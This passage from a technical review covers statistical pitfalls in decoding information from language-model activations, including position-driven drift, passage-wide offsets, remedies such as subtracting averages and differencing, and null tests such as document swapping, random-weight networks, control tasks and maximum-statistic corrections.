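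The relative size of the position part can be measured by dividing its largest singular value by that of the whole centred activation. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 across layers for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2. The difference may arise because GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token at the start, while Llama 2 encodes position only inside its attention heads. For Llama 2, the ratio also varied with the text, from 0.07 on Wikipedia articles to 0.21 on program code. Both models are old, so the ratio should be measured again for newer ones.

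Even when the ratio is low, a linear decoder can rely on position, because it can put a large weight on a direction with little variance. One direction that tracks position cleanly is enough to reproduce the example above.

The average activation at each position traced a smooth curve that occupied only about 9 dimensions in Llama 2 and 11 or 12 in GPT-2. Another model, BLOOM, produced a similar curve when given random tokens. BLOOM therefore generates at least part of this drift whatever the text is about.

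### Three measures of drift in Gemma and Llama

Lubana and colleagues went beyond the mean. They analysed Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed English text.

Their first measure estimates how many directions the activations occupy at a given position. It takes the activations at position $t$ from $M$ passages, scales each to length 1, averages the squared dot products over all pairs, and inverts the result:

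$$d(t) = \left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \bigl(x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)}\bigr)^2\right]^{-1}$$

If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the average squared dot product is $1/k$ and the measure equals $k$. As mentioned earlier, the number of dimensions it gave grew steadily along the text in both models. The researchers conclude from this that activations hold more information as the text goes on.

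That is plausible, but part of the rise could occur because the formula doesn't subtract the average activation. Suppose all activations at some position share a fixed component that makes up half of their squared length, and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 other directions. The measure is then about 4. If the shared component shrinks to a fifth of the squared length at a later position, the measure rises to about 25, although the number of directions hasn't changed. Subtracting the average activation at each position first would show how much of the rise this explains.

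Shuffling the positions within each passage gave a stationary surrogate for comparison. Its dimension stayed nearly constant, as it had to, because every position then held a random activation from its passage. The surrogate shows how flat a stationary curve looks with this amount of data, but not why the real curve rises.

The second measure is autocorrelation. For tokens spaced evenly along the text, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each activation and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary sequence, these similarities would depend only on the lag, but in both models they also depended noticeably on the position. For the surrogate, the researchers again enforced stationarity, this time by replacing each similarity with the average of all similarities at the same lag.

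For the third measure, they projected each activation onto the space spanned by the $w$ activations before it and computed how much of the variance across passages the projection preserved. The figure quoted earlier, up to 80% with 500 preceding tokens, comes from this measure.

Judging the 80% figure requires knowing how much variance 500 unrelated directions would capture. If the variance of Gemma-2-2B's activations were equal in all 2,304 directions, 500 random directions would capture $500/2304 \approx 22\%$ of it. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, they would capture 12%. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which raises the baseline. If 100 of the 2,304 directions held half of the variance and the other half were spread evenly, 500 activations drawn independently from the same distribution would capture about 51%. The fairest comparison is therefore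 a projection onto 500 activations from a different passage. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline but don't define it in their description of the method.

The projection's weights are also fitted using the activation it has to match, so 80% is an upper limit on what a linear forecast from those 500 activations could achieve. These measurements motivated Temporal Feature Analysis, the method behind the split into predictable and new parts described earlier.

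### A component shared by the whole passage

An activation may resemble those from hundreds of tokens earlier because information fades slowly, or because every activation in the passage contains the same offset. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, separated these two causes in five models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters.

They took 500 passages and subtracted from each activation the average at its position, so drift in the mean couldn't contribute. After dividing by the typical length, they computed

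$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi_T\bigr]$$

where $\phi_t$ is the resulting activation in layer $\ell$, $T$ is the last position and $\tau$ is the lag. In the shallowest layers this autocorrelation died out within a few tokens. It was generally higher in deeper layers, and in the deepest ones it levelled off at a plateau that stretched across the whole passage.

Each activation can be written as $\phi_t = m + \delta_t$, where $m$ is the passage's average activation and $\delta_t$ is the deviation from it. Subtracting $m$ eliminated the plateau in Gemma 2 9B, so the plateau came from this constant offset rather than a slow decay.

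They then shuffled the positions within each passage as a check. The average product of two activations at different positions is

$$\frac{1}{T(T-1)} \sum_{s \neq t} \phi_s \cdot \phi_t = \lVert m \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{T-1} \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert^2$$

After shuffling, the expected value is nearly $\lVert m \rVert^2$ at every lag, so the curve must be flat. Subtracting $m$ brings it close to zero. Gemma 2 2B's activations showed this pattern, which follows from the algebra.

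Shuffling was more informative when Cagnetta and Acevedo applied it to the output of sparse autoencoders. They counted how many consecutive tokens each dictionary direction stayed active for. A direction that is active often will have longer runs by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run grew from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones, but after shuffling it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at every layer. Some features therefore stay active for longer in deeper layers than chance would explain.

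The sum of each layer's autocorrelation over all lags rose with depth more or less throughout each network. With the passage average removed, this total rose only through the first half and then levelled off, so the increase in the later layers comes from that shared offset. Removing the offset also made the total match the run lengths better in most cases. In Gemma 2 2B on the Pile, it raised the correlation across layers between the total and the mean run length from 0.86 to 0.94, but in Gemma 2 9B the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.54.

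The researchers also removed individual directions from the activations. Removing a persistent direction lowered the autocorrelation during its run by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and text, while removing one that was active but not persistent lowered it by less than 1%. The comparison somewhat favours the persistent directions because they tend to be larger. In Gemma 2 9B on Wikipedia text, they accounted for about four times as much of the activation's squared length as the non-persistent ones did.

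Every token of a passage shares the same offset, so a decoder can use it to identify the passage. This makes leakage from random train-test splits, which put tokens from the same passage in both sets, especially harmful in late layers. But the offset can also carry real information about topic or style, and Cagnetta and Acevedo caution against treating it as an artefact.

### When the content changes but the average doesn't

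Subtracting averages helps only if the average is what drifts. Cagnetta and Acevedo also trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences in which properties other than the average change with position. Each sentence starts as a single hidden symbol. In each of five rounds, every symbol is replaced by a pair of symbols, which produces a sentence of 32 visible symbols.

In the network's first layer, activations at odd positions represented almost only the current symbol. At even positions, where a pair ends, they represented almost only the pair's hidden parent, which accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance. A single decoder for the parent, fitted to all positions, would mix even positions, where the layer represents the parent, with odd positions, where it mostly doesn't, even after subtracting each position's average activation.

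The third layer kept longer-range symbols active across many positions, and its autocorrelation fell in steps instead of smoothly. Measured back from position 31, the autocorrelation dropped by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8. At lag 7, the earlier activation is at the end of an eight-symbol block, where the network can represent the hidden symbol that generated the block. At lag 8, it is one position earlier, before the block is complete. Ordinary text isn't divided into regular blocks, but information may similarly collect at the ends of phrases or sentences.

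The same experiment gives a reason to distrust high scores near the start of a text. There are 32 symbols, and fixed rules limit which pairs can occur, so only 32 different texts are possible at position 1 and 256 at position 2. Both counts are smaller than the activations' 768 dimensions, so a linear decoder can generally recover any function of such short texts, even from a network with random weights.

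The relation between activation and target can also change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a decoder to tell true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer, and recorded the activation at that word. They then tested the decoder at later points in a conversation, scoring it by how much higher it rated the true answers than the false ones.

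A short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" turned the score negative. The decoder might have been detecting which answer the model should give, so the researchers fitted a new one that also had to work on opposite day. They tested it on scripted conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras. The score stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions, but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

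Subtracting averages can't correct for a reversal of sign. If the activation is $v$ in the first half of a text and $-v$ in the second, with $v$ equally often 1 and −1, the average is zero everywhere, and the pooled correlation with $v$ is zero even though the activation determines $v$ at every position. Separate decoders for the two halves would solve this case. They wouldn't be enough for Gemma, because at the same point in the conversation the direction still separated true from false answers for one kind of question and had flipped for another. The results don't show whether some other direction would separate them throughout.

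### What the remedies remove and what they cost

In the example with a trend and two unrelated noises, the correct answer is a correlation of zero, so we can see how well each remedy works:

| Remedy | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Subtract the average at each position | 0 |
| Include position as a control variable | 0 |
| Fit and score separately in windows of 10 positions | 0.01 |
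| Fit on positions 1–50, test on 51–100 | 0.20 |
| Use differences between neighbouring positions | 0 |
| Subtract the average of each passage | 0.50 |

(The figure for the control variable is the correlation left between activation and target once position is accounted for.)

Subtracting position averages is usually the first thing to try, but estimating them takes a fair number of training passages. If only 20 passages are long enough to reach position 800, the average there has a sampling variance one-twentieth of the activation's variance. Smoothing over neighbouring positions helps, and Song and Zhong's smooth curves suggest that it loses little. Extreme activations can also spoil the averages. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that in Qwen3-8B, a second token, in addition to the first in the passage, sometimes has an activation 10 to 100 times longer than the rest. When they measured how well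 sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, they excluded any token whose squared length was more than 20 times the median, which removed less than 1% of tokens.

Subtracting the average activation at each token position also removes any real information that coincides with position. After subtraction, a decoder for the number of characters in a story can show only whether the activations reflect more or fewer characters than usual at that point. If position completely determines the target, nothing remains to decode. The method also assumes that the drift follows the token count. If a trend depends on the fraction of the story completed and the stories differ in length, subtracting these averages will remove only part of it.

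When position is a control variable, the regression predicts the target from the activation and position together. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the activation gets the same weights as if we had first removed whatever position predicts from both the activation and the target. (With ridge regression, this holds if the penalty applies only to the activation's weights.) Giving each position its own constant is the same as subtracting position averages from both. Modeling the effect of position as a straight line or gentle curve requires far less data, but leaves behind any drift with a different shape.

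The combined decoder's score needs to be compared with the score from position alone. In the example, position alone explains 50% of the target's variance, and adding the activation explains no more. Someone who reported only the combined score might credit the activation with all 50%.

Fitting a separate decoder in each window is the most flexible remedy, because it works even when the code itself changes. But with ten windows, each decoder gets only a tenth of the tokens, and, as with a retention curve, good scores don't show that the windows share a code. We also have to score each decoder within its own window. If we combine the outputs of all ten decoders in the example and correlate them with the target, we get about 0.70, which is higher than the 0.50 we started with. That correlation comes entirely from each decoder having learned the average target of its window, not from the activation.

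Testing on unseen positions helps more with detecting the problem than with fixing it. In the example, the trend continues into the second half, so the correlation there is still 0.20. But the decoder's estimates are far too low and $R^2$ is about −1.5, which is a good reason to report both measures. Failure at new positions can also mean that the code has changed, as in the temporal generalisation matrices. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a related problem in models trained to report the activity of a neuron at a given token. Training on only part of the possible positions gave the models a positional bias, and what they had learned failed at longer lengths.

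Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous token. It turns a straight-line trend into a constant and needs no other passages, so it suits a single long recording. But it removes slow information along with slow drift. If the target correlates at 0.99 with its own previous value, and the activation equals the target plus independent noise of the same variance, the correlation between activation and target falls from 0.71 to 0.10 after differencing. Differencing can also make a hard target trivial. For example, the number of open brackets depends on all the text so far, but the change in that number depends only on the current token.

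Subtracting each passage's average activation removes constant differences between passages, which is useful for studying changes within a passage. It does not remove a trend that all passages share, as the table shows. It may also remove the information the researcher wants to decode, such as the passage's topic. Song and Zhong found that passage averages cluster by topic, with a typical cosine similarity in GPT-2 of 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters.

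The passage average includes later tokens, so after subtracting it, the result can't show when information became available. Averaging only the preceding tokens avoids this, but that average is unreliable early in the passage. Subtracting the passage average also creates negative correlations between tokens. In a passage of $T$ tokens, unrelated values end up with a correlation of $-1/(T-1)$, which is negligible for 200 tokens but −0.25 for five.

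Researchers who write the text themselves can prevent the confound altogether. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives models lists of 20 statements of the form "the apple is in Box C" and decodes the object from the activation at the box's letter. The objects appear in random order in each prompt, so position carries no information about which object is in the box. A second decoder recovers the statement's place in the list from the same activations, so object and position are decoded separately. Natural text rarely allows this, though researchers can sometimes choose passages so that each value of the target appears equally often at each position.

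### A short diagnostic routine

1. Plot the mean and variance of the target, the length of the activations, and the number of available passages against position. Leave out the first token and look for other extreme activations.
2. Fit a decoder that receives only the position. If it scores about as well as the activation decoder, the result so far may be nothing but drift.
3. Subtract position averages computed on the training passages, refit, and score the decoder on what remains of the target.
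4. Score each position or window separately, using squared error as well as $R^2$.
5. Fit on early positions and test on late ones, then the reverse. A good correlation with a poor $R^2$ suggests a shift in the average or the scale, while a correlation near zero or below suggests that the code has changed.
6. If the code has changed, fit a decoder per window, and check whether it changed for all examples or only for some, as with Gemma's questions about consciousness.
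7. Pair each passage's activations with the target from another passage at the same positions, and repeat the original analysis. Any score that survives the swap comes from trends common to all passages.

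## Testing a decoding score against chance

The last step of that routine, swapping targets between passages, produces a null distribution, which is the set of scores an analysis yields when the relation of interest is absent. A researcher can also remove the relation by scrambling the target, giving the words arbitrary labels, or replacing the trained model with an untrained one. Each method destroys something different and leaves the rest intact, so a score well above one null distribution may be ordinary in another.

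### Four ways to break the link in EEG

Geirnaert and colleagues made the most careful comparison of nulls in their EEG study of 121 listeners, mentioned in connection with CCA. The listeners heard an 876-second story. Some of the story's eight features described its sound, such as the loudness contour, and others marked the onsets of phonemes, words and punctuation marks. For each listener, the researchers tested a ridge decoder on each of 175 five-second windows, each time after fitting it to the rest of the recording.

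The 1–1.1 Hz loudness contour is nearly uninformative but still scored high, so the researchers compared four kinds of surrogate to find out what each feature would score by chance. All four keep the decoder and its reconstruction the same and change only the feature that the reconstruction is correlated with.

**Random shuffling** puts the feature's values in random order. The shuffled feature jumps about while the reconstruction changes smoothly, so the null correlations cluster tightly around zero. This compares the reconstruction with a feature that has no structure over time. Real speech always has such structure, so the test is far too easy to pass. For example, the correlation between the two unrelated slow signals from the CCA section was typically about 0.10 in size. Shuffling one of them shrinks this to 0.01 and puts the one-sided 5% threshold at 0.016, which unrelated signals of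 this kind would exceed about 43% of the time.

Shuffling doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. *Attention rhythmically samples multi-feature objects in working memory*, a study of human behaviour, analysed the same data with shuffling and with a method that models the autocorrelation. The results differed in part, but the rhythms were similar in both analyses.

**Circular shifting** moves the feature along by a random number of samples and wraps the end to the beginning. This preserves the autocorrelation, so it tests only whether the alignment in time matters. But a slow signal hardly changes when it moves by a few samples. In the EEG data, many surrogates were still partly aligned with the original, and the distribution of null correlations had a second bump at high values. Discarding the small shifts solves this only for long recordings. The loudness contour stays correlated with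 itself for about 2.5 seconds in either direction, so 100 independent shifts would require a window of 4.25 minutes. Similarly, a target that stays correlated with itself for 50 tokens would require a document of 5,100 tokens. The method is still used where recordings are long enough. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a study of monkeys, uses it because it preserves the autocorrelation.

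**Phase scrambling** splits the feature into waves of different frequencies, gives each wave a random starting point, and adds them back together. This tests whether the feature could be any stationary, Gaussian signal with the same strength at each frequency. The method can produce any number of surrogates, but it smears out sudden onsets. It also gives every surrogate the same spectrum, although another five seconds of the story would have a different one.

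How much that matters depends on the data. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* tested two versions of phase scrambling on simulated neurons, along with two methods that replace the behavioural data. All four produced about 5% false positives, the expected rate.

**Misalignment** compares the reconstruction with a real stretch of the feature from elsewhere in the story. This tests whether the reconstruction matches what the listener heard at that moment better than it matches other speech of the same kind. The surrogates come from real speech, so they have its natural variation. But the method needs a long recording whose statistics stay roughly constant, and the two stretches must be far enough apart that the feature is no longer autocorrelated between them.

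Geirnaert and colleagues prefer misalignment, but they point out that there is no true null distribution to check the four methods against. The only requirement they think all four methods share is that the null correlations average zero.

### From null correlations to a threshold

Finding a 5% threshold by counting takes thousands of surrogates, because the result depends on the few that happen to land in the tail. Geirnaert and colleagues instead fit a curve to all of them. Correlations can't exceed 1, which squeezes their distribution near the ends, so the researchers first apply the Fisher transform:

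$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \frac{1}{2} \ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

For $N$ independent samples and no real relation, $z$ is close to normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{N - 3}$. Samples from speech or text aren't independent, so the researchers keep the normal shape but estimate the spread from $n$ misaligned pairs:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2, \qquad r_{5\%} = \tanh(1.645\, \hat{\sigma})$$

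The number 1.645 is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

Suppose a decoder reaches a correlation of 0.10 on a document of 2,000 tokens, and that misaligned pairs give a spread of 0.08. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.)

| | Tokens treated as independent | Spread from misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| One-sided 5% threshold | 0.037 | 0.131 |
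| $r = 0.10$ in standard deviations | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| p-value | 0.000004 | 0.10 |

The same correlation that seemed to be overwhelming evidence is no longer evidence worth reporting. About 160 independent samples would also give a spread of 0.08, so for this purpose the 2,000 tokens are equivalent to about 160 independent samples.

To check the method, the researchers generated up to 100,000 misaligned correlations per listener and window length and treated them as the ground truth. A curve fitted to only 1,000 of them gave thresholds with an actual false-positive rate within about 0.3 percentage points of the intended 5% on average. Fitting a curve was more accurate than counting when there were fewer than 10,000 correlations.

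### Putting different targets on one scale

Dividing by the spread also makes scores for different targets comparable. Geirnaert and colleagues call $\operatorname{artanh}(r)/\hat{\sigma}$ the null-normalised tracking score, and its significance threshold is 1.645 for every feature. On this scale the 1–1.1 Hz contour dropped from near the top to last of the eight features, well behind the rest. The full loudness contour, its rising edges and the phoneme onsets scored highest. The researchers estimated that the average listener would need about 93 seconds of recording for the 1–1.1 Hz contour to become significant, compared with 17 seconds for the full contour.

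The same reversal could easily happen with a language model. If a decoder reconstructs the topic of a text at $r = 0.30$ with a null spread of 0.15, and a marker for nouns at $r = 0.12$ with a null spread of 0.02, the normalised scores are 2.1 for the topic and 6.0 for the noun marker.

The normalised score measures how much evidence there is for a relation, not how strong the relation is. It rises with the length of the text, so only scores from texts of equal length are comparable. A quantity that changes slowly, such as the topic, takes few independent values in a passage, so its score can be low even if the activations represent it very accurately.

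The score also has a practical reading. Suppose we hold a reconstruction next to two candidate stretches of the target, the right one and a wrong one, and choose whichever correlates better. If $d$ is the average $z$ of the true pairs divided by the typical spread of $z$ (pooled over true and misaligned pairs), we choose correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $d = 1$ that is 76%. In the EEG data this formula was off by only 0.37 percentage points overall.

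### Borrowing the target from another document

The EEG method of building a null by misaligning reconstructions and targets doesn't suit text, because activations and targets drift with position. If we compare a reconstruction from the start of a document with a target from its end, the null loses the trend they would normally share, so that trend counts as evidence of decoding. Circular shifting has the same flaw, since it moves values from the end of the document to the beginning.

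A better version for language models keeps the positions and changes the document:

1. Fit the decoder on the training documents and reconstruct the target for every test document.
2. Cut the test documents to the same length.
3. Correlate each reconstruction with its own target, token by token, and average over documents.
4. Reassign the targets at random among the documents and compute the average again.
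5. Repeat the reassignment about 1,000 times and see where the real average falls.

This procedure is an inference from Geirnaert and colleagues' argument and isn't an established standard in work on language models. Its closest precedents are in animal research. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* starts from the observation that a neuron representing the value of an action should correlate better with the values from its own recording session than with those from other days. The researchers regressed the activity of two simulated neurons on the values from every session. The t-values at the resulting 5% boundaries were well above 2, the usual textbook threshold for significance. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* describes almost the same steps as the list above. The researchers cut all sessions to equal length, summed the correlations between neural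 activity and behaviour over sessions, and compared the sum with 1,000 random pairings. This method assumes that sessions are exchangeable, but not that trials within a session are independent. For a language model, it would likewise assume that documents are exchangeable, but not that tokens within a document are independent.

Keeping the positions has a side effect: the null correlations no longer average zero. In the earlier example, where activation and target both equal the position plus unrelated noise, a reconstruction correlates at 0.5 with its own target and also at 0.5 with everyone else's. The true pairs don't stand out, which is the right answer. If the noises were correlated at 0.5, true pairs would reach 0.75 while mismatched pairs stayed at 0.5. Geirnaert and colleagues would treat a null average far from zero as a sign of badly chosen segments. Here it measures what the shared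 trend alone contributes, and the threshold has to include it:

$$r_{5\%} = \tanh(\hat{\mu} + 1.645\, \hat{\sigma})$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the average $z$ of the mismatched pairs and $\hat{\sigma}$ is now their spread around that average. Subtracting position averages first, as in the previous section, should bring $\hat{\mu}$ close to zero.

Averaging over documents makes the test much more sensitive. In the EEG study, most five-second windows were not significant individually, but the average over 175 windows was significant for every feature in most listeners. If 50 documents each have a null spread of 0.08 around zero, their average has a spread of $0.08/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.011$ and a threshold of about 0.019. An average correlation of 0.10 would easily exceed that threshold, although the same correlation in a single document would not be significant. Averaging reduces the spread but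 leaves $\hat{\mu}$ unchanged, so adding more text does not remove the effect of a shared trend.

The meaning of a good score also depends on the choice of partner documents. If we pair Python files with other Python files, a good score means that the reconstruction follows a file's own brackets better than those of a typical Python file. If we pair them with novels, almost any sign that the model recognises code would be enough for a good score. Near-duplicate partners make the test too strict, because the supposedly mismatched pairs actually match.

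One can also mismatch the documents before fitting the decoder. A decoder fitted to true pairs divides its weights between the trend and the content, but one fitted to mismatched pairs can use all its weights for the trend and may predict it better. Refitting therefore shows how much the whole procedure can extract from trends alone. This requires mismatching both the training and the test pairs. In their check with shuffled beliefs, Dai and colleagues trained on scrambled targets but tested on real ones. Geirnaert and colleagues object to such designs because they test the training of the decoder more than the relation itself.

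Sometimes researchers can generate new targets instead of reusing existing ones. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a study of mice, the side on which a stimulus appeared didn't depend on the animal's behaviour, so the researchers could simulate extra sessions from the same random process. They used other null distributions for the animal's choices and movements. They needed these nulls because the recording probes drift slowly in the brain, which can produce significant correlations between unrelated signals. Someone decoding beliefs from artificial hidden Markov sequences could likewise simulate as many surrogate sequences as they needed.

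### Decoding from networks that have learned nothing

None of the null tests so far change the model. A score that beats them shows that the activations contain information about the target, but activations contain information about the text even before training. To find out whether training contributed anything to the score, we can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment of 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, without correction for the number of tests, found regions of the fish's brain that predicted the emotional content. The paper argues that interpretability research needs similar controls, and proposes running each analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. The p-value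 is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real network as one of the possible draws. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any $B$. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.01 with 100.

The researchers tried this on three tasks, using 100 random networks for each. The first task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from BERT, an older text model, averaged over each sentence at each layer. A linear decoder scored far above chance at every layer of the trained model, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the random networks' scores.

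That result makes sense because a randomly initialised BERT still gives every word its own vector. The average over a sentence is then a scrambled word count, from which a linear decoder can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The trained model's later layers scored somewhat higher than the random networks, so a test with more than the 1,000 sentences used here might show a clear difference.

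The second task was to decode each word's part of speech, again from BERT. Only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the random networks, and the margins over the random networks were much smaller than the margins over guessing. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it can be decoded from the word's identity, which random layers largely preserve.

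For the third task, they decoded the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time they randomised the layers but kept the trained table of starting vectors. Those vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the final layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones. In the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations, because the random networks scored almost alike. $R^2$ can't exceed 1, so the standard deviation must have been below 0.025. The improvement is real, but much of the geographic information that could be decoded from the model was already in the starting vectors.

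These experiments used two kinds of randomisation. Randomising everything tests whether training helped at all, while randomising everything except the starting vectors tests whether the layers added anything to them. The paper also recommends randomly rotating the activations, which takes almost no compute. Unless the researcher scales each coordinate separately, this null is useless for a ridge decoder, because the decoder rotates its weights to match and gets exactly the same score.

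The activations of untrained transformers also retain a surprising amount of information about earlier text. Networks usually start with small random weights, which make attention nearly uniform across all earlier tokens, so each activation includes a rough average of the text so far. A decoder can use this average to detect the topic or a word from much earlier in the text. Retention curves and decoders for slowly changing targets therefore need the random-network comparison as much as sentiment decoders do.

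Newer models show similar baselines. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual activation coordinates for recognisable features, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5:

| Model | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

The researchers attribute the excess over 0.5 in untrained models to similarities between the starting vectors that persist through the random layers. With a cutoff of 0.75, they found none of 175 features in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models and 11 in the untrained Mistral. They used only one random network per model ($B = 1$), which is enough to see that a baseline score of 0.5 would be wrong but limits the smallest possible p-value to 0.5.

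A cruder baseline uses a random vector for each token instead of a network. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes training decoders on these vectors and subtracting their score from that of decoders trained on the real internal states. This removes what a decoder gains from learning which labels are common. Random vectors don't contain the averages of earlier text that a random transformer computes, so they are a weaker baseline for anything that depends on context.

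### Arbitrary labels as a test of the decoder

A flexible decoder may succeed by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to measure how well a decoder can memorise. They gave each English word a random part of speech and kept it for every occurrence, so "walk" might always be labelled a preposition. Since the labels are arbitrary, a decoder can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as the decoder's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

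They tested decoders on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model of the time:

| Decoder | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, but it could learn nearly any labelling, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear decoder was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4).

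Researchers still use the method; *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, applies it to part-of-speech labels. But the method has drawn two serious objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label.

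*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on arbitrary labels measures only the decoder. When the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, this accuracy dropped substantially for all three decoding methods tested, so it must also depend on the activations. A layer might therefore have high selectivity only because word identity is hard to read from it, which could be what happened with ELMo's second layer. Selectivity is useful for choosing between decoders on the same activations, as in the table, but doubtful for ranking layers or models.

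A control must share the properties of the target that could explain the decoding score. Assigning a random label to each word is therefore a poor control for targets that unfold over many tokens. The number of open brackets, for example, depends on the whole text so far and changes slowly, and random labels have neither property.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) used ratings of word meanings to relate a storyteller's brain activity to that of 22 listeners. As a control, they gave each word a random rating but kept its timing, so the null still included any effect that depended only on when words occurred. To find the delays at which the relation appeared, they used phase-scrambled brain signals instead.

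*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether the vectors in Pythia-160M's output table reveal categories of words. A category might stand out only because its words are common or short, so the researchers compared each category with random sets of tokens of similar frequency, length and capitalisation, shuffled labels only among similar tokens, and fitted a decoder to such surface properties alone. They used 20 random draws for each category and type of null, so a category passes at the 5% level only if its score is higher than all 20.

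### Thirteen thousand tests at once

Decoding every layer at every time step produces many scores, so some are likely to be high by chance. With 26 layers and 500 positions, there are 13,000 scores, each computed across documents. If the activations carry no information about the target and we test each score at the 5% level, we should expect 650 false positives. Neighbouring layers and positions have similar activations, so false positives tend to form patches, and a patch in, for example, layers 12 to 15 around token 200 could be mistaken for a real effect.

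*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* maps correlations between sentiment and the leading principal components of every layer in a random-weight BERT, using 300 film-review sentences. Some cells in the map were nominally significant even though the network was untrained. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they expect that a correction would remove these cells. Sentiment can also be decoded from whole layers of the same network, and a correction wouldn't remove that result, because the layers do carry information about the words.

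The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 13,000 tests, each score needs a p-value below 0.0000038, which is about 4.5 standard deviations above chance. We would need about 260,000 surrogates to reach a p-value that low by counting them. The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap, because 13,000 similar scores have fewer chances to produce a high score by luck than 13,000 unrelated ones.

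The maximum-statistic correction takes the overlap into account:

1. Reassign the targets among documents, using the same reassignment for all layers and positions.
2. Compute all 13,000 scores and keep only the highest.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Take the value that 5% of these maxima exceed, and accept only real scores above it.

If there is nothing to find, the highest real score behaves like one more draw from the list of maxima. It has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the chance of any false positive on the map is also 5%. Using the same reassignment everywhere preserves the similarity between neighbouring scores. If that similarity makes the 13,000 tests equivalent to 200 independent ones, the threshold is about 3.5 standard deviations, instead of the 4.5 required if all 13,000 were independent.

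Before taking the maximum, we put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each score's null average and dividing by its null spread. Otherwise, a few positions with unusually noisy scores, perhaps because few documents reach that far, would supply nearly all the maxima and set the threshold for all the others. The method also accounts for reporting only the best layer, because we pick the best layer for each surrogate too.

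A researcher who can tolerate some errors may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted scores. Hong and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method to do this. The method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ scores. It finds more real effects than the maximum-statistic correction. It suits a rough map of where information is, but not a claim about one particular layer and token, which may be among the 5% that are wrong.

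Which of these tests a result needs depends on the claim:

| Question | Null | What passing it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reconstruction match a target with its time structure intact better than one without? | Target values in random order | Very little, since slow unrelated signals often pass |
| Does the exact timing matter? | Target shifted along the document | The alignment matters, though a shared trend can also pass |
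| Is the target more than a random signal with the same spectrum? | Phase-scrambled target | The match depends on this particular signal, if its statistics are constant |
| Does the reconstruction follow this document in particular? | Another document's target at the same positions | The activations reflect this document's content beyond shared trends |
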